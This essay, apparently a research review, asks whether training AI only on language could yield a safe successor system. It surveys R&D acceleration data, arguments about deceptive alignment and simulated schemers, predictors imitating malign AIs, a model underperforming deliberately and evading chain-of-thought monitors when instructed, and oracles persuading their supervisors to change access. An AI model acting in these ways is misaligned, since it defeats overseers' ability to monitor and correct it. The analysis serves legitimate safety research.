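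Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. In the standard version of that objective, the best possible model gives an output y a probability

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

where ρ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Even if the original model were a perfect copy of HCH, this optimum would be HCH distorted by the reward. With the 2019 value of 0.1 for β, one extra point of reward makes an output about 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero, a far weaker penalty, and every 400 steps it replaced the original model in the comparison with the latest one. Over a long run, little was holding the model to its starting point.

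How much this matters depends on the reward. If the model is looking for a proof that a program can verify, people can use the proof without knowing how the model found it. Advice on how to design a safe successor can't be checked that way. The reward would have to come from people or another model, and the optimum would be whatever advice they rate most highly. Hubinger saw the same problem in approval-based amplification. He considered a fallback in which developers infer a reward from the assisted human's answers and train on it with RL. This would avoid rewarding approval directly, but he accepted that HCH would no longer be the optimum.

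Power sampling would give up less. Applied to a model that imitated HCH perfectly, it would sample from a sharpened version of HCH, so people could still reason about the result. If HCH gave the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each, sharpening with α = 4 would raise the right answer to 84%. But if the other 60% of HCH's answers were all the same mistake, sharpening would make that mistake more common and reduce the right answer from 40% to 16%. A checkable reward can correct such a mistake, which any method that relies only on the model's own probabilities will reinforce.

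## Whether a language model can help build the next AI system

Hubinger's original test was whether the first advanced AI system could help people design the second. RL has brought large gains in solving competition problems, but that is only a small part of helping to design an AI system.

Helping to build the next AI system is in some respects an undemanding task. It requires no motor control, and human researchers can do the parts the model is bad at.

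But Hubinger also said that the help had to be competitive. The system has to help about as much as the ones rivals use, and those keep improving. By 2026 a language-only team would have been competing with companies whose models wrote most of their code.

### How much of AI research passes through text

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, using a list from Epoch AI. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of the form each kind of work takes, and is not part of that list.

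| Phase | What it covers | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Discussion and plans in words |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Words, formulas, some sketches |
| Build | Code and datasets | Code |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware | Commands and logs, plus machines that somebody must install |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | Numbers, graphs and words |
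| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Words |

Nearly everything in AI research, apart from graphs and hardware, is done through text, so it is a favourable case for Hubinger's argument. Few other kinds of skilled work leave such a complete written record.

Predicting text may not teach a model everything it needs to do AI research. No document contains the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so even a model trained on a great deal of text can only guess it. Researchers also publish their code and successful experiments but seldom write down why they dropped other ideas. A model that learns by imitation therefore has far more examples of building things than of deciding what to build.

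### Asking an oracle how to build an AI

Hubinger's plan was for people to ask an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how to build their next AI. He didn't describe what working with one would be like, but a researcher might ask why a training run has become unstable, and the oracle might suggest a cause and write a correction. The researcher would then run the corrected code and copy any error message into the next question. A person would have to take part in every step because the oracle doesn't operate the computer itself.

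Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows what this costs. If a system speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a project, running and fixing it takes 40%, and deciding what to try and interpreting the results takes the other 30%. An oracle that makes only the writing ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.37. An agent that makes the writing, running and fixing ten times faster speeds it up by a factor of 2.7. Even an infinitely fast agent couldn't speed it up by more than a factor of 3.33 if people did the rest at their old pace.

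The formula counts only the hours spent on each part, so it omits the value of good advice about what to try, which can save a team from a project that would have failed. An oracle with excellent judgement might therefore be worth more than an agent whose main advantage is speed.

Data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, come close to comparing chatbots with models that can run code. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. For the last part of that period, engineers had chatbots and copied short pieces of code from them into their editors. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

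The company saw no rise in this measure while its models only answered questions. But the models were also improving throughout, and the chatbots of 2024 gave poor advice. Nobody knows how much engineers would have gained from a 2026 model that could only give advice.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

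This covers most of one phase of research. It is little evidence of who decided what the code should do, and the amount of code is a weak measure of its value. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

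Even an accurate answer to the survey question wouldn't tell us how fast AI itself was improving, since experiments also need computer chips and time to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. The estimates differ so much that the same survey result could mean a small acceleration or a very large one.

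In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

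None of it was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require a system to identify a problem, work out a solution, then develop, test and deploy it with no human involvement.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the index levels. Because Anthropic used its own model to rate its own model, the ratings may be too generous. But that would probably inflate the February and August figures alike, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,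 Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

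OpenAI's AI interns still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This count excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced for researchers. This share may understate how much planning the agents do, because a decision about which experiment to run may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

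### When nobody has fixed the goal

These figures all come from companies measuring themselves, and most of the work they cover has a clear aim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the question behind each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The people who had written those papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't look up the unpublished answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

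One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing, a virtual machine and access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software and handle a few other matters, such as a deadline extension. Of the 11 project collaborators who said what they had expected, nine had thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors instead.

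The research was poor. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the authors first tried, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents then wrote up weak negative results, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

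The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds of review, this copy never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

That last result matters for the oracle because the model was better at criticising a paper than at acting on the criticism, and Hubinger's plan leaves the acting to people. A researcher who got the same review might have recognised the serious objection and started again. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so the AI reviewers may reject every paper.

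Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The agents handled the code well, so a lack of pictures or physical experience probably doesn't explain the failures. The agents failed to judge when evidence was good enough and when to abandon an idea, and people document these judgments less than any other part of research.

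Anthropic's results fit this division. In one test, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

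In one of Anthropic's tests, models do something close to the oracle's job. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong approach. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

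Anthropic had deliberately chosen cases where the human researchers did badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The suggestions are therefore useful to a researcher who knows when to ask for them, but one who always followed them would correct many mistakes and also abandon many good moves.

### Whether the pace has changed

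If AI systems are helping to build their successors, the successors should arrive faster or be better. METR looked for signs of this inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. About six weeks earlier, according to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more,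 without claiming that the pace had doubled.

METR's estimate fits Redwood's guess better than it fits Anthropic's view that a doubling would take ten times the uplift the company had seen. The uplift may have grown enormously between March and October, or causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks.

People at Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous work. This is encouraging for Hubinger, whose plan always had people doing the building. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

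Outsiders can't check much of this. METR had access to internal data and about 15 interviews, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that the public knew about automated AI research almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR's report is still an improvement on a company's own account.

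### What a clean test would need

The 2026 evidence supports the view that AI research is done mainly in text and code. Models read instructions, papers and logs, write code and commands, and by several measures do a large part of the work. But the evidence doesn't show whether imitation of language alone could have produced these models. Their developers also trained them with RL, most of them can process images, and they do their research by running tools. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, any of these might be responsible, as might the models' initial training on text.

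To separate them, a developer could start from a single base model trained only on text and make two versions on the same budget. One would learn only by imitating people's answers, including answers people wrote with the model's help, as in imitative amplification. The other would be trained with RL. Researchers would then use each version both as an oracle that only answers questions and as an agent with tools. Another group of researchers would work without AI help.

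Kirgis's unpublished questions would suit this test, though it would need far more than two questions. Human researchers would write the papers in the oracle groups and in the group without AI, so the graders could assess them without knowing which version, if any, a team had used. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of the original design. If teams with the imitation-trained oracle did as well as teams with the RL-trained agent, that would strongly support Hubinger. If the RL-trained model did much better despite having seen only text, the result would favour Irving's version of the claim.

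The developer would need to choose the training text carefully, because the web now contains a great deal of writing by models that went through RL. A base model trained on that writing would pick up some of RL's benefits by imitation, as smaller models have by training on R1's outputs. Using only older text would avoid this but would leave out most of what people have learned about training modern AI. The developer would probably have to add recent papers and code written by people, which are getting harder to identify with confidence.

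The result would also have to be a rate, because Hubinger's claim is about keeping a lead. Suppose a cautious team is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. Agents then double its rivals' pace, while an imitation-trained oracle raises the team's own pace by half. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. On these numbers, language-only training would be competitive if the oracle helped the team finish its next system within that year, but not if the work took two years.

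## What training on language means for a system's goals and for oversight

A team might accept a slower route to advanced AI if it were safer. Some people expected language-only training to be safer because a system that only predicts text may have no aims of its own, and because people can read what it writes. Others worried that a system would learn too much from human text about the people who have to control it.

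### How a text predictor might become an agent

Kokotajlo's dilemma applies to language models only if training on text can produce an agent with its own aims. In the comments under his post, he admitted that he had no good argument either way, but he suggested several ways it could happen.

He thought agents might be a good general solution to hard problems. An agent can pursue almost any goal, even in a complicated environment, whereas a list of rules or a lookup table has to grow as the environment gets more complicated. If predicting text is difficult and varied enough, training might produce an agent.

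Training might also favour parts of a network that plan ahead across many small updates. Such a part could give up some accuracy now to gain influence later, perhaps by sabotaging a rival part.

Kokotajlo's third suggestion was that an agent could arise inside a predictor that was not itself an agent. To predict what someone will write next, a model might simulate that person deciding what to write. The simulated person might realise they were inside a model being trained and cooperate until training ended.

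John_Maxwell replied that an accident of this kind is different from agency that improves prediction. Preventing agency that improves prediction leaves a team with a clearly worse predictor (he suggested a 20% penalty as a threshold), while a team can prevent accidental agency and may lose nothing. He suspected that sabotage within a network would make the predictor worse, so competition wouldn't favour it. He found the simulated person more plausible but "fairly surmountable", and didn't explain how to surmount it. Kokotajlo answered that simulating a person might be a real benefit, if no competitive predictor can avoid simulating something like a human writer.

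John_Maxwell also doubted that agents were a powerful solution, since RL had found so few commercial uses by 2019. Kokotajlo replied that someone could have dismissed neural networks on the same grounds twenty years earlier. Kokotajlo was right not to read much into RL's early record, given how much developers now rely on it. But RL's success shows only that developers gain by training agents on purpose, which is little evidence about whether training a system to predict text creates agents by accident.

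Kokotajlo later conceded that pretrained models probably weren't agents or "situationally aware" (aware of being models in training), but he still said they might become dangerously agentic in the limit. He was referring to the models that existed at the time, and simulating a person clever enough to cause trouble would probably require a much better predictor.

### Predicting a world that contains other AIs

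Even a predictor with no goals can produce dangerous text if it predicts what a dangerous author would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could use a powerful predictor safely despite this risk.

A language model can be compared to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The cameras correspond to the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training data. The model treats a prompt as text that exists and infers what kind of world would contain it. If a user supplies the announcement of a research project and asks for its results from a year later, the model has to predict a year of research.

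Hubinger and colleagues hope that such a model would be myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never shapes its output to make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor has no reason to seize computers to predict better, although it might describe doing so if it were predicting an agent that would. They think this objective is so simple that training is more likely to produce it than most others. They call conditioning a predictor the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model.

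The most serious problem they discuss is that the model may predict the output of another AI without anyone realising. Suppose a model expects people to write 99% of future research papers and AI systems to write 1%. Suppose it also expects one human paper in 2,000 to be brilliant, and one AI paper in two. If a user asks for a brilliant paper, the probability that the model is predicting an AI author is

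(0.01 × 1/2) / (0.01 × 1/2 + 0.99 × 1/2,000) ≈ 0.91

The better the work a user asks for, the less likely it is that a human wrote it, so the model would usually write what it expects an AI to write. That AI might be malign.

Users could ask for papers by human authors, but a prompt can specify only what the model would observe, such as a human name under the title, and can't guarantee that the name is genuine. This remedy has also become harder to use since 2023, because AI now writes a noticeable share of the web. Imitative amplification has an advantage because developers know who wrote the answers in its training data.

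### The case that imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more strongly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person.

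Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments that an imitator might cause extinction anyway. One is that a model that imitates people must be able to imitate their planning, so it contains something that can plan, and the best plan for many goals might involve seizing control. They reply that a planning routine only returns a plan. If it works out which emails would get a computer factory built, nothing happens until someone sends them. The imitator uses the plan to predict what a person would do, and has no separate mechanism for carrying it out.

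Another argument is that good prediction requires a part of the model that decides what to pay attention to, that this part has accuracy as its goal, and that it might try to take over the world to get more computing power. But its choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, which ends when the model makes its prediction. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. It would have no evidence for the more complicated theory that they can also affect the outside world.

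Cohen and Hutter's most important reply to Hubinger concerns deceptive alignment, which he and others described in 2019. A model might have one part that can imitate people and another, with its own goal, that plans to stop the imitation after training. Until then, this scheming part only approves the other part's output. Cohen and Hutter write that a "rock could do that", and argue that training should therefore replace the scheming part with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They accept that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on how the network is built.

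A critic on an online forum objected to the starting point, arguing that nobody has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so we can't learn from history what a person would do with it. Another reader replied that there would be many imitators and that none would gain such power overnight. The critic also thought imitation was probably safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to produce godlike abilities.

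That reason doesn't help Hubinger much, because amplification is meant to take an imitator beyond human ability. There are also no historical examples of how a tree of people like HCH behaves. Cohen and Hutter's replies about planning and deception may still apply to a model that imitates such a tree, but their simplest argument, that no human has ever done this, is much weaker in that case.

They don't extend their reassurance to RL agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study the usual compromise of using RL but penalising the model for moving away from its base model. They argue that this penalty can't be relied on to control an advanced agent when the base model is a predictor.

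One reason may be that the penalty for a harmful action can be small. In an unfamiliar situation, where it is hard to predict what a person would do, a sensible predictor gives some probability to strange actions. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that always took that action would lose only 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69 points of reward, at the 2019 penalty strength of 0.1. Starting from a safe imitator therefore doesn't guarantee a safe agent.

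### What researchers have found in base models

If prediction alone produced agents, base models might show signs of agency before any further training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model responds differently to text it wrote itself. This ability is useful to an agent because its past outputs are its own actions. A predictor never sees the effects of its outputs during training, so its training does not encourage the ability.

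The researchers measured how uncertain models were about the next token when reading their own answers and those of other models. They compared checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. The base model was about equally uncertain in both cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain when reading its own text, but only if the text appeared as the assistant's reply. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to other formats, and RL with checkable rewards strengthened it.

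This supports Kokotajlo's concession about pretrained models, but it is less reassuring about imitation. The first sign of self-recognition came from supervised fine-tuning, and imitative amplification is a form of it. Training a model on a single character's answers may be enough to change how it treats its own output. But greater certainty is very different from having goals. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that part of the effect comes from a simple mechanism, in which a model becomes more certain when it has predicted recent text well. Base models have a weaker version of this mechanism too.

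*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining on text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, developers should ask which character they have selected and what it is like. Anthropic's summary of the work, *persona selection model*, leaves open whether further training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character, and raises the possibility that longer training will make models less like characters.

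Training on text about AI can affect the assistant character. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

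| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with closely related training documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. All four models then went through the same further training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

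A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a leaning towards misbehaviour. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option may act differently on real tasks. The fall to 9% is large enough to matter despite these problems. A predictor with no goals of its own may still learn from its training text how an AI is likely to behave.

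The data used to pretrain base models is also changing. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, describes a model whose pretraining includes records of agents carrying out tasks in the last three of its five stages. A model that learns to predict such records learns to continue them, and so to act as an agent would. Kokotajlo's concession was about models trained mostly on ordinary text, so researchers would have to check whether it holds for these newer ones.

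### Leaving people out of the training data

A system that has read millions of arguments, confessions and sales pitches has learned a lot about how people think and how they mislead each other. Hubinger cites an argument by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant that it would be safer to build a system without this knowledge. Such a system would be much less able to trick its supervisors. It might also be less likely to become an agent, since learning to model agents such as people could make a system more like one.

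In the corresponding proposal, which he calls STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use tools that reveal its internal workings to check that it never processes anything else. The system might design very valuable drugs or materials without learning anything about the people who would use them.

Language models seem to learn about minds from text. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from false-belief tests on the OLMo 2 models. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves them to a shelf. A reader who keeps track of what Anna knows will expect her to look in the drawer. In the control version, Anna sees the move, so her belief is true.

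During pretraining, small models came to score lower on the false-belief version, and larger models came to score lower on the true-belief version. The models' answers therefore depended on what the character knew, but the larger models may have learned to predict a false belief whenever a story resembled the well-known test. To rule this out, researchers would have to train models on text that excludes the standard versions of the test.

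STEM AI would be a poor way to build a safe successor. Hubinger points out that its safety depends on never thinking about people, so it can't work on making AI systems do what people want. It might speed up the design of powerful AI without making that AI safer. He also thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably be dangerous, since almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources. It might also create another system that thinks about people, even if it never did so itself.

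Amplification and debate couldn't use a STEM AI model, because both require the model to understand people. Any safety in Hubinger's language-only route comes from having people at the centre of it, while any safety in STEM AI comes from their absence, so one system can't have both advantages.

Experience with text about AI suggests that removing only the most dangerous text about people would help to a limited extent. Tice's team used a list of terms to filter out about 9% of their pretraining documents, which helped, but much less than adding good examples to unfiltered text. Removing all information about people would be far harder, because people wrote nearly all the text there is. Even a physics textbook reveals what its author expects students to misunderstand. A model trained without any information about people would also have trouble understanding their requests.

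### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A person or another model can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. This seems a major advantage over an agent trained in video games, which might plan just as well without producing anything a person could read.

Some people who depend on this advantage have warned that it may not last. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which described it as valuable but "fragile".

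Training on text doesn't by itself keep a model's reasoning readable. A model trained to imitate people's written reasoning has a higher loss whenever its reasoning stops looking like theirs, which puts some pressure on it to stay readable. A reward for correct answers adds no such pressure, and R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. Imitation also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is honest, since the human reasoning it copies may itself be the after-the-fact justification that Irving described. Hubinger and colleagues add that anyone who relies on a predictor's chain of thought has to know what kind of reasoner it is predicting.

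The clearest sign of deterioration came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the content of its chain of thought, which is less likely to reveal misconduct. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. The company's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

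These results show what Astra can do when told to evade its monitors, and they aren't evidence that it tries to do so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in apparently innocent reasoning, and thinks their absence may largely confine the risk to tasks that need less reasoning. The company considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

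The two findings are hard to separate, however. If the monitors behind those flags rely partly on the chain of thought, a model whose reasoning reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Checks on what the model did, such as which files it changed, would be more convincing. OpenAI says the results show a need for audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run their internal activations through the same layers several times, so more of the reasoning can take place between one written token and the next. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work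 on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

A looped model can learn only from text and produce only text, yet do most of its reasoning as internal numbers rather than words. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends on the design of the network and on what developers reward. Competition may push both away from readable reasoning, because a model runs faster if it doesn't have to write everything down.

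### What a system can do with words alone

A system that only answers questions can't pick up a weapon or disconnect a power station, but it might manipulate its gatekeepers, as Kenton and colleagues warned of language agents. They drew on a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and others of such question-answering systems, called oracles. Armstrong and his colleagues considered an oracle that runs on a single isolated computer, can be reset by people, and can read background information but not change it. They concluded that even this oracle would still be dangerous, though it might be safer than an unrestricted AI.

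*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how persuasive language models are. The study, by the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, consisted of four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

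The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants and debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, did better than every human group.

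| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | Additional shift produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

As coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

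In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving false information.

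That is a problem for any training method that rewards a model for human approval, because the model could win approval by making more claims, true or not. Debate offers some protection because an opponent can point out false claims, whereas the persuaders in these experiments had no opponent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. This fading matters a lot for elections but less for an oracle, which has to persuade a supervisor only once to get an access setting changed.

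Supervisors may be harder to persuade than the participants were. They know they are dealing with an AI, they can follow fixed rules, and the stakes are much higher than £1. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue. Still, the experiments make it hard to rely on one person's judgement, though they don't show that a model could persuade its supervisors to release it. Supervisors could limit an oracle to short, slow replies, which would remove its advantage over skilled debaters. But the oracle would still be as persuasive as those debaters, and a team using it for research would lose much of the benefit.

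Most developers now connect their models to tools instead of restricting them to conversation. In 2026, language models with tools accessed real computer systems without authorisation. Limiting a model to text therefore provides little protection unless developers also control what the text can reach.

Hubinger's oracle would have no tools, but a team that asks it how to build the next AI will run the code it suggests. Few people can check thousands of lines of unfamiliar code for a subtle flaw, and a team under more competitive pressure has less time to try.
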